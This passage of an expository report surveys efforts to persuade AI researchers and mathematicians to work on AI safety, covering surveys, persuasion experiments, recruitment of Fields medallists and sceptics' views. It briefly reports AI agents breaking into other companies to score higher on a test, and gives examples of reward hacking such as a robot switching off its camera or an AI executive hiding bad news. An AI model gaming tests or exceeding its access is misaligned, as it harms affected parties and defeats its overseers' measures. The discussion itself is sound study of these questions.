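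None of the 13 researchers who had told Gates they might work on the problem later reported any new action. Almost all of them had said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The 12 who did act had either said no or never discussed the question. This pattern may be chance, since the numbers are tiny, but advocates should be careful about counting interested researchers as recruits.

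### Eight introductions to AI risk

Later in 2022 Gates and Collin Burns asked roughly 28 researchers, drawn at random from those who had published at three machine-learning conferences, to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had written a series of blog posts called "More is Different for AI". Sam Bowman, who works on language models, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had each written an essay for other researchers. The test also included an essay by Russell, a talk by Paul Christiano, and Gates's own talk about the interviews, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*. The last two pieces came from Open Philanthropy staff: an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard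 with deep learning, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power. Gates and Burns reported the following order, where 1 is best:

| Introduction | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Bowman | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| Schulman | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Russell | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Christiano | 6= | not ranked | 4= |
| Cotra | 6= | 6= | 4= |
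| Carlsmith | 8 | 6= | 8 |

In their comments, the researchers asked for experimental evidence and to hear from people who work on AI. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on extinction or fear. Effective altruists tended to love the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, so an advocate who passed on a personal favourite would often have chosen badly.

Readers on LessWrong soon pointed out that liking an essay is different from being persuaded by it, and one noted that an article on an unrelated subject could have won. Steinhardt's posts mostly argue that AI systems can gain unexpected abilities as they grow. They barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, so there is less in them to dislike. Another reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's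 talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field and why people in it are worried.

Gates agreed that the pieces differed in content as well as presentation, and that the post about the results should have made this clearer. There was no data on what researchers thought after reading each one. Gates added that advocates disagree about how much researchers need to think about extinction to do useful alignment work. If they don't need to think about it much, an essay that interests them in the technical problems is a success even if they never worry about extinction. But the most popular essay could be nearly useless if the work goes wrong without that concern.

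The criticism is correct, but Gates's talk is a partial exception. It came second even though it is openly about alignment and existential risk. It was built around the opinions of researchers much like the audience, so it could deal with objections they had. The participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not paid them yet, which might have made them kinder. Gates, however, thought they seemed happy to criticise.

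### The author or the argument?

Another LessWrong reader suspected that the ratings mostly reflected status, because the same claim sounds deep from someone you respect and speculative from a stranger. Gates thought that status clearly mattered. It can't explain the whole order, though, since Gates was not an AI researcher and ranked above Russell, who had co-written the field's standard textbook. Christiano had helped invent a widely used method for training language models, but still ranked in the bottom half for how much raters liked his piece.

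The reader suggested giving the same texts to different people under different authors' names. Gates replied that the team lacked the time, money and access to researchers. Such an experiment could avoid deception by using sincere recommendations. A famous machine-learning professor and an unknown philosopher would each recommend the same two essays, one technical and one philosophical. The experimenter would show each researcher one essay with one recommendation, ask about AI risk before and after, and check six months later whether they had read or done anything more. If both essays are more persuasive when the professor recommends them, status matters. If the technical essay is more persuasive whoever recommends it, content matters too. About 130 researchers would be enough to detect a moderate effect (half a standard deviation) of either status or content.

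The nearest thing to this so far is a survey by Severin Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four texts that a computer had assigned at random:

- The essay by Russell that Gates and Burns had used.
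- A well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies.
- Part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, which describes a dramatic near future.
- A WIRED news story about misuse of AI that mentions neither AGI nor extinction, for comparison.

Participants found Russell's essay the most convincing, but no text changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. They became slightly more concerned whichever text they read. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. The results still suggest that five minutes of reading is unlikely to convert an AI researcher. One participant complained that a text's discussion of rapid growth in computing power reminded them of "the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books". Yudkowsky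 had tried to separate his argument from Kurzweil's growth curves in 2002, but more than 20 years later, opening with the growth of computing power could still put a researcher off.

Field thinks scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Some of the survey's results fit this. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence". People who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, were also much less likely than those who didn't to think someone can always turn an AI off (15% against 41%). But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and the sample included safety researchers, who are both worried and familiar with it. When Field gave participants some of the missing material in an experiment, their views barely changed. Either the texts were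 too short or unfamiliarity is not the main obstacle.

People who have not heard the argument seem easier to persuade, at least outside AI research. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after the event. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts on it, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction and had just listened to Soares, who co-wrote the survey, so some may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Most were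 not AI researchers. Still, the pattern is plausible, since an expert has usually heard the argument already and either accepted it or found a reason not to.

### A hundred conversations in Tübingen

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, learned by trial and error how to talk to academics about AI safety. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, from short chats at a poster to invited talks. Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but if he began with extinction, they took him less seriously, and some suspected him of wanting attention. He did better when he began with a technical problem, such as the fact that nobody can see why a neural network does what it does, and asked what might go wrong if a far more capable system worked the same way.

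Many of Hobbhahn's conversations turned to the risk of extinction after half an hour. He preferred to say that there were plausible arguments for it and that experts were very uncertain, which he found more persuasive than "We're all gonna die". A reader replied that if advocates avoid the subject, academics will go on confusing AI safety with self-driving cars and fairness, a confusion Hobbhahn had met himself. He answered that he objected only to starting with extinction, which seems reasonable as long as the conversation lasts long enough to reach it.

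Hobbhahn found that professors and postdocs dismissed the problem more often than students did, but in Gates's interviews, more highly cited researchers were more likely to accept the arguments. Both results are weak, because Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors and Gates's sample was mostly junior. It may also matter who is asking. Gates's interviewees had agreed to an interview with a Stanford researcher, while Hobbhahn was a student telling senior colleagues that their field had overlooked something important.

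Hobbhahn stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers worry about AI and what a listener could do about it. He found that both sides enjoyed this more. Researchers took a paper more seriously than a blog post, even before peer review. Telling academics to drop their research was pointless because they had to publish to keep their jobs, but he could suggest a related topic. For example, someone who designed rewards for robots could study how to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. But some people only wanted to relabel their existing work as safety research, a temptation Hobbhahn admits he had felt himself.

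Even people who agreed that the problem was very serious rarely did anything about it. In a later comment, Hobbhahn said the lawmakers, journalists and campaigners he now talked to were much more receptive, but that probably fewer than one in ten changed what they did.

### Arkose's one-to-one calls

Arkose, a small non-profit, offered conversations like these as a service. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held calls with 311 machine-learning professionals, many of them professors or research engineers. The calls averaged 37 minutes. The caller explained the large-scale risks, connected safety research to the person's speciality and suggested jobs, grants or courses. With academics, Arkose often stressed that safety was a serious field in which they could publish at the top conferences and get funding.

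About half of the participants (52%) gave feedback straight after the call, and 78% of those said it would speed up their involvement in AI safety. Even if no one else benefited, that is about 41% of everyone called. Arkose estimated that each call cost roughly $1,000, which works out to about $2,500 for each person who reported a speed-up. This would be very cheap for a new safety researcher, but Arkose considered a gain of one to three months a great outcome. The answers may also overstate the benefit, because people tend to be polite just after someone has spent half an hour helping them.

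The participants were also self-selected. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 researchers a week, and only 2.3% responded. Of the people it reached this way, 46% knew nothing about AI safety beforehand, so the calls did reach newcomers, but only those curious enough to answer a stranger's email. Gates's random sample is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while Arkose's results are more useful for judging what happens when an advocate contacts many researchers and talks to those who show interest.

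Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. Funders gave it little feedback, and it guessed that they feared a call that went badly might put an important researcher off the subject of AI risk.

Most of the people Arkose did not find by email were referred or applied on their own, often after contact with MATS, which trains safety researchers, or 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Surveys of such people show who is likely to be interested. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* found more sympathy for alignment research among AI researchers with at most five years' experience and among those who had already thought a lot about human-level AI. It also found that the vast majority of people who answered a survey about an introductory AGI safety course planned to look for a job next. But people who sign up for a course are already partly persuaded.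 Asking them, or people already in the field, what convinced them leaves out everyone who read the same material and did not change their work.

### Problems that need no belief in extinction

An advocate can also skip the argument and offer researchers a problem they would enjoy. The best-known attempt is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano, Schulman and Dan Mané. In 2011 Amodei had told Tallinn that "unfriendly AI" was too vague to work on. Five years later he and his co-authors wrote about accidents that a cleaning robot might cause:

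1. *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route across the room.
2. *Reward hacking.* Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or switches off its camera.
3. *Scalable oversight.* Its owner can't check every item it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
4. *Safe exploration.* It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
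5. *Distributional shift.* It learned to clean offices and now has to recognise that a factory floor is different.

A researcher could work on any of these problems without having an opinion about superhuman machines, and could test solutions on existing systems. But each problem gets worse as the robot becomes more capable. For example, an AI chief executive that hides bad news to get its plan approved is also reward hacking.

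"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave researchers what many of Gates's interviewees later asked for. Those interested in alignment wanted a specific question, and some of the others wanted to see the danger in current systems. Hobbhahn was still sending the paper to academics in 2022. Other writing by Steinhardt and Schulman, who co-wrote the paper, also did well in the reading test, which suggests that they had a sense of what their colleagues would accept.

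Critics of this approach worry that people who don't share the motive will choose the wrong problems. A researcher who cares only about publishing will pick a version of reward hacking that fits a six-month project, and may never ask whether the solution would still work on an AI more intelligent than its designer. Safety research can also improve products, as the work on learning from people's judgements did. A field full of such researchers may look like a large group of allies, while few would give up anything to reduce the risk.

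Even so, this is probably the best first step with an established researcher, because it requires so little of them. It has also become easier to connect to the larger worry. In 2022 Gates had to use a hypothetical chief executive as an example, but an advocate can now start with the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July 2026 to score higher on a test.

### Chatbots that argue for AI risk

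A chatbot can hold many conversations at once and answer each person's own objection. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) describes a chatbot that argues AI is likely to kill everyone ("x-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing people that humanity may be at risk of extinction). Mikhail Samin had practised on Uber drivers and parliamentary staff. He worked out from their questions which piece of information each of them was missing and explained only that. He then wrote instructions for the chatbot to do the same.

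Users could rate how helpful a reply from the chatbot was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The 24 ratings had a median of 5 out of 10 and an average of 4.46. This is very weak evidence of persuasion. In the comments on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Samin admitted that people who leave ratings may not be typical. Some users gave a zero because they already agreed, and some AI safety researchers gave high ratings although they can hardly have changed their minds. One user told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded, not six, and should stop. The chatbot kept arguing for six. A human advocate would probably have noticed that this user already agreed about stopping.

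Another commenter described a better measure. His group asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, once before and once after they read an article or watched a video. Between about 30% and 65% added AI or moved it up the list. The question doesn't mention AI, so it gives less of a hint about the desired answer, although the article or video is itself a large hint.

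The evidence that chatbots persuade is much stronger on other subjects. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 AI models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems changed people's minds on social and political issues more effectively than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. A chatbot might make the case for AI risk better than most advocates, but these participants were members of the public talking about politics. AI researchers know more about AI than most listeners and have their own reasons to resist. Many of them may also not want the conversation. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that the most persuasive exchanges were long and full of information, and that nobody knows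 how often people would choose to have them outside an experiment.

### Choosing arguments because they convince

The testing made some advocates uneasy. In the discussion of the reading test, one LessWrong member suggested first introducing AI safety as uncontroversially as possible, in a way that fits what researchers already believe, and giving them a few months to think before bringing up extinction. He compared this to a remark about propaganda, that you can't choose people's conclusions but can influence what they spend time thinking about. Another member found this frightening because the technique was "symmetric", meaning that it works equally well for true and false claims. If the case for AI risk depended on such techniques rather than on being true, this member argued, advocates should "burn them with fire".

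The first member withdrew the comparison to propaganda but defended the method. He had never proposed saying anything untrue, and he would welcome the same approach from people who doubted AI risk. He expected the truest arguments to win if everyone began with the points their listener found most sensible. He also thought it more honest to suggest a topic than to push for a conclusion, because listeners who think for themselves may discover the advocate is wrong.

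His position is easier to defend when the listener knows what the conversation is leading to. Hobbhahn started with technical problems but would talk about extinction if asked, and anyone could read his views online. Problems arise when an advocate leaves out the conclusion because the listener would object to it. Sullivan had made much the same point to the Extropians in 1996, when he warned that the most useful recruits would look into what they were told.

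Choosing a clear explanation over a confusing one misleads nobody. One newcomer to effective altruism wrote that stories about paperclips and sudden intelligence explosions had made him dismiss AI risk as stupid. He took it seriously only after reading a blogger who left out nanotechnology and self-improvement and began with premises most people accept, such as that computers are fast, remember everything and can plan well enough to win at chess. The blogger's principle that premises should be more plausible than the conclusion is good advice for finding the truth as well as for persuading.

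Testing for persuasion alone is riskier, because it favors whatever persuades people, whether or not it is true. In the UK experiments, chatbots were most convincing when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the more claims they included, the less accurate they tended to be. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that falsehood is not much of an obstacle to persuasion. An advocate who tested 50 versions of the case for AI risk and kept the most convincing might, without meaning to lie, choose the one with the most impressive errors, which AI researchers would be the first to find.

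Samin said his team had worked hard to keep its chatbot to correct and valid arguments, and he refused to publish its instructions because other people could use them dishonestly. One reader did not see how AI safety advocates could win a contest between debating chatbots, because their opponents have many billions of dollars to spend. Another asked whether a chatbot could convince people just as well that AI is *not* dangerous, which would be easy to test. If the same system could move researchers equally far in both directions, its successes would not be evidence that its conclusions were right, and advocates would have reason to distrust any ally it had won.

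## Can leading mathematicians be recruited to AI safety?

AI safety advocates have come to use the name of Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, as shorthand for anyone brilliant enough to make progress where ordinary researchers have not. Tao won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in 2006. Advocates have suggested hiring him, or people like him, since at least 2014. They reason that nobody knows what a solution to alignment would look like, so a few extraordinary minds might matter more than hundreds of good ones.

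### Five million dollars a year

Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist, made the most detailed plan. *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money* (Colbourn, 2023) suggested paying Tao and others about $5 million each to work on alignment for a year. Colbourn would invite Fields medallists, Nobel laureates, champion programmers and anyone else whom leading alignment researchers would want on a "dream team". They would start with a two-week retreat, with their families if they wished, and spend one week reading and the other talking to alignment researchers. Those who became interested could stay on for a sabbatical. Their universities might also get a few million dollars for giving them leave.

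Yudkowsky had already said that MIRI would gladly pay Tao if he turned up wanting to work on the problem. But whenever Yudkowsky asked about approaching such people, advisers told him that money could not make them work on something that didn't interest them. He added that MIRI had found this true of ordinary professors. One reader asked whether Tao had said no or had never got in touch. The latter would mean little, since he may hardly have heard of MIRI.

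Mathematicians do sometimes move for money, or at least to wealthy employers. Abhinav Kumar left MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and the Chinese company Huawei hired four Fields medallists, though they kept working in areas close to their earlier research. Ken Ono, who left the University of Virginia for the start-up Axiom Math, told Physics Today that his salary there was similar to his university pay, though he also has shares in the company. Money seems to work best when the new job resembles what the person already enjoys. Colbourn answered that few people have turned down an enormous sum, and that a mathematician with no taste for luxury could use it to found an institute.

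Yudkowsky also doubted that the money would buy good work. He wrote that "legible geniuses" have proved themselves in fields where people can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one. They may do worse in a field without that feedback, and neither they nor their funders would know. Colbourn replied that someone should at least try. Trying would show whether such people could be recruited, but if Yudkowsky is right, it would still be hard to tell whether they had achieved anything.

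Nobody ran the trial. Colbourn says that people at the main funders of AI safety, including Open Philanthropy, knew of the idea, but none was keen enough to fund even a retreat. He thinks they were afraid of doing harm, for example by interesting brilliant people in making AI more capable. In November 2022, when he was about to publish, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder was a major donor to effective altruism. By the time Colbourn published, he thought it was too late for the plan to be the best option, and he gave priority to a worldwide halt to AGI development.

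Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, one of the people best placed to recruit Tao, had raised the subject with him but hadn't asked him to start. On the company's podcast in 2022, Hassabis said that when AGI was close, developers should pause and the world's best scientists should study the systems, perhaps even proving things about them. He called this "Avengers assembled", after the film superheroes. He had told Tao that the problem was more pressing than Tao's mathematics, but admitted, "I didn't quite tell him the full plan of that".

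### A draft email to Tao

In June 2022 a LessWrong user called P. decided to email Tao directly, and gave other readers until the 23rd to object. In the draft, titled "Have you considered working on AI alignment?", P. told Tao that two leaders of AI research organisations wanted him, and quoted Hassabis's podcast remark and Yudkowsky's comment about paying him. P. granted that alignment might not be the most interesting problem to Tao but called it "very very important and urgent". P. added that if Hassabis was roughly right that AGI was 10 to 20 years away, it would deeply affect Tao and his family. The email ended by recommending an introductory course and an online forum.

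One reader had "a bit of a sinking feeling" about the email. Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's judgement of what was urgent, and people who tell strangers what is urgent are often trying to push them into something. The email also appealed to two men whom *P.* admired, as though Tao should do what they said. P. explained that it was meant to draw on Tao's trust in Hassabis as an AI researcher. This wasn't a silly idea, since status probably does affect whom people listen to, but Hassabis had not agreed to lend his name. P. had even anticipated that Tao might wonder why these people weren't writing to him themselves if they wanted to hire him.

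A reader with a background in mathematics pointed out that Tao's blog already attracted cranks who told him he was wasting his time and should study their theories. Tao ignored them, and he would probably take P. for another one. The email contained no technical argument that might have set it apart. Another reader suggested that P. imagine getting a stranger's letter about deflecting meteorites and ask what it would have to contain to deserve a reply.

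Others worried about what a failed attempt would cost. Each clumsy email would make Tao less patient with the next, and if readers took P. as an example, famous people might soon face phone calls and office visits about AI risk. They proposed other approaches:

- Go through someone Tao already listens to, or ask a professor who takes AI risk seriously, such as Jacob Steinhardt, to write to colleagues.
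- Find an alignment problem in a field he likes, such as random matrices (grids of numbers chosen by chance).
- Try Maxim Kontsevich, a Fields medallist who had said on a 2014 panel that AI might match people at mathematics within his lifetime, and that working on it might be immoral.
- Look for young people with impressive technical work who are less busy and less famous.
- Pay 100 top researchers $1 million each for a year, and offer $100 million to whoever solves alignment.

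P. gave up on emailing Tao after hearing that someone with a better chance would soon contact him. When a reader later asked for news, nobody in the thread reported any.

The best of these suggestions was probably to look for less famous people. A mathematician without Tao's fame gets fewer such requests and has more to gain from a new field. In a separate discussion, one advocate who had used Tao's name as shorthand changed his mind and proposed funding large numbers of new PhDs, most of whom would later get permanent posts. He argued that mathematicians who cared mainly about money would already work in finance, but that nearly all mathematicians want a secure job before 35.

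### Scott Aaronson names his terms

The same reader who compared the email to crank mail suggested trying Scott Aaronson instead. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, studies what computers can and can't do efficiently. He had said on his blog that he might take a year's leave to think about alignment for $500,000. Within days he announced that he was joining OpenAI for a year to work on it. According to Colbourn, a couple of blog readers had asked Aaronson directly what it would take to get him to work on alignment, and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, then made him a serious offer.

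Hardly any of the objections to P.'s email applied to Aaronson. He had stated his terms in public, had known the arguments and the LessWrong community for years, and had taught Paul Christiano, who was by then a leading alignment researcher. His field was also much closer to AI than most of Tao's work. The offer came from someone who could hire him. Earlier that year Aaronson had said he would need a technical problem that grabbed him, yet he took the job without one, so a direct offer may matter more than advocates assumed.

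Aaronson stayed at OpenAI for two years. His best-known work there was a way to mark a language model's text so that people could later identify it. A model gives each possible next word a probability, then uses random numbers to pick one. Aaronson's method replaces those with numbers that a secret key generates from the preceding words. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the numbers more often than they would by chance. OpenAI built a prototype but had not released it when he left in 2024. The method could help expose cheating and propaganda, but it does not address the danger of losing control of a superhuman AI. His recruitment was a success, but it produced nothing like the breakthrough that advocates hoped to get from Tao.

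### MIRI's mathematical problems

MIRI tried to make alignment interesting enough that mathematicians would work on it without being paid millions. From about 2012, it told people that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one, and it tried to isolate parts of it that mathematicians would enjoy.

One piece concerned an AI that builds a more capable successor. The first AI can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs a more general argument that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor acts only after proving an action safe. This argument requires the first AI to assume that anything its own rules can prove is true. But the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.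 The AI can safely rely on the proofs of a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation's rules have to be weaker than the last. Someone could find this puzzle fascinating without believing that AI will kill people.

The approach did attract some people. John Baez, whom Yudkowsky had failed to win over in 2011, spent a week at a MIRI workshop on logic and probability in December 2013 and blogged about it, but he did not change careers. Scott Garrabrant, who had earned his doctorate in Tao's department at UCLA, joined MIRI and led its work on assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. But MIRI recruited only a handful of researchers this way, none of Tao's standing, and it later mostly gave up hope of finishing its technical programme in time.

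Critics say many of the problems were too hard or not yet well defined. For example, MIRI wanted a theory of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, but nobody could say what a correct theory would have to satisfy. One researcher concluded that alignment was more a philosophical problem than a mathematical one. The puzzles MIRI could state precisely had little to do with neural networks, which don't choose their actions by proving theorems, so solving the puzzle about successors, for example, might not have made ChatGPT any safer.

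### What mathematicians objected to in 2026

In 2022, an advocate writing to a mathematician had to argue that AI might one day be very capable, but by autumn 2026 this was obvious. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new internal model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 open problems as well as the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?* reports that the company's 6 October release contained 372 results.

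Mathematicians responded mostly by defending mathematics. On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. The "misalignment" in the title is between the companies' aims and those of mathematics, so signing the declaration doesn't show that a mathematician is worried about extinction.

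The advisory group that OpenAI wrote about has similar concerns. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an outside board, but they set up an independent, unpaid group called AGMAI instead. It advises companies on matters such as how to release large numbers of results. Thirty-two mathematicians also met at Harvard in October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) does name AI safety as one aim of partnerships with industry and government, alongside discovery and human understanding.

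The declaration gives advocates a natural way to start a conversation. Its signatories already believe that a company can train a machine to score well on a measure while missing its purpose. Many alignment researchers worry about the same thing in much more powerful systems.

### Jacob Tsimerman

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then announced he was going to OpenAI to work on safety. According to Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he thought AI safety was the most important question of the time and that he could best work on it inside an AI company. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports that the decision drew harsh criticism.

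Tsimerman was worried about AI before he was famous. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people into five categories. His co-author, Andrew Critch, was an old friend from mathematics camp who had worked at MIRI. Nobody has shown that Critch persuaded him, but the friendship fits the advice P. received about approaching people through someone they already know.

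AI was also threatening the part of mathematics Tsimerman liked best. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) says he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. He expects AI to end mathematics as a profession, and a summary of his TOE podcast interview says he was grieving as he left. In 2022, an advocate trying to recruit someone like him had to compete with the pleasure of proving theorems, but by 2026 AI had made that pleasure much less secure.

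In September he became scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a new organisation he had co-founded. It will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members at a time to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). The first full semester starts in January 2027. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided the initial $10 million.

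This looks a lot like Colbourn's fellowship, which the same funder had not wanted to try, but a Fields medallist is in charge and it is far cheaper. Even if the institute spent the entire $10 million on its first 30 visitors, that would be about $333,000 each, a fifteenth of what Colbourn wanted to offer.

In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman says that "we don't have the right ideas yet" and that mathematicians are comfortable working without them. He wants to know how to tell from the "pile of numbers" inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions. This question is about the systems that companies build, unlike MIRI's puzzle about successors.

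### Problems to work on and jobs to refuse

Other mathematicians have tried to help colleagues start working on AI safety. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* ran for six weeks in late 2025. Its organisers said they held it because many mathematicians wanted to contribute but didn't know how. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* in Toronto had room for 60 students in autumn 2026.

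Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, set out to write a survey inviting mathematicians into AI safety. While he worked on it, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems. He has put them online, grouped into eight research programmes, for anyone to work on. The collection gives newcomers somewhere to start, but AI may now be able to solve many precisely stated problems itself. People may be more useful for judging which problems matter, and Yudkowsky doubted that geniuses from other fields could do that.

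Another academic mathematician has been trying to persuade colleagues one at a time. In 2025 the colleagues responded with "incredulous stares", and in 2026 they also asked, "So what should I do now?" The mathematician reports persuading about 20 personal contacts that the chance of catastrophe is above 5%, by sharing views when the subject came up and recommending Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This number is the mathematician's own estimate and measures private concern rather than action. There is no count of those who were not persuaded, and some friends may have agreed out of politeness. The mathematician hesitated to try this with ten times as many acquaintances, because the conversations sometimes required being forceful and probably worked only where there was already trust.

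The mathematician was mainly asking colleagues not to join OpenAI. Senior people were leaving for the company without having thought about the danger for five minutes, and talking them out of it seemed much easier than turning them into safety researchers. Tsimerman had thought about the danger for years and went to OpenAI because of it, so the two disagree about where a worried mathematician should work. Some people who discussed the appeal thought it is hard to accept a problem if all you can do about it is turn down a job. Tsimerman's institute, which is independent of the AI companies, will offer some mathematicians another option in January, but only 30 at a time.

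## Why do some well-informed technologists stay unpersuaded?

Some of the technologists whom advocates most wanted to persuade have heard the argument for AI risk many times and still reject it. Neither they nor the advocates are typical of AI researchers. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5%. According to Field, roughly 40% gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. Yann LeCun, who puts the chance at effectively zero, and MIRI's leaders, who put it above 90%, are both far from that median. The survey is three years old, and answers may have changed since AI agents began breaking into companies.

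Many researchers seem to hold mixed views. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. An advocate who asked only one of these questions could easily mistake such a person for an ally or an opponent.

### Larry Page and Richard Sutton on AI successors

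Musk told the jury in April 2026 that OpenAI would not exist if Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist" (Fortune). Courthouse News explains the term as someone who prefers humans to digital life-forms. Musk also argued that AI would be safe only if nobody trying to make money controlled it, but Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged his own AI company is for-profit.

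Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page argue at a party, also described their disagreement in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. By his account, Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that digital minds would not destroy everything people care about.

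The way philosophers use "speciesist" in arguments about animals helps explain Page's view. They argue that if a pig suffers as much as a person, its suffering does not matter less just because it is a pig. Similarly, if a machine can think, feel and enjoy its existence, it seems arbitrary to value it less because it is made of silicon. Someone who believes this can accept that AI will replace people without seeing this as a catastrophe, just as parents do not usually mind that their children will outlive them.

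Advocates can agree that it doesn't matter whether a mind is made of silicon and still reject the conclusion. They fear an AI that pursues some pointless goal and might not feel anything, so a universe full of its copies could contain nothing of value. They can also care about digital minds and object to killing the people who already exist. Field's results suggest that many advocates do care about digital minds, and "speciesist" seems a poor description of the safety researchers who answered, though there were very few of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.29 for the claim that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about, while academics averaged 3.29 and industry staff 3.21.

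Richard Sutton, the reinforcement-learning pioneer who attended the Puerto Rico conference, has defended a similar position in more detail. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed humanity, and gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide for everyone how the world should be run.
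2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks people can choose to see these successors as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

Most advocates would accept all four claims, and the last is more or less their own argument, but they disagree with Sutton about what follows. Even if some kind of succession is inevitable, its date and the character of the successors may not be, and people have good reason to care about both. The comparison with children also assumes that AIs will share our nature. Children share most of their parents' nature before anyone starts to bring them up, and nobody knows how to ensure that with an AI. Sutton already expects AI to become powerful, so an advocate would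 do better to ask him which successors he would not be proud of and how anyone could avoid building them.

### Would a coffee robot resist being switched off?

LeCun doesn't want AI to replace people, and he has always said that it won't try. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator" that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce such a drive "any more than horns do". LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where he then worked, and Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces that discussion.

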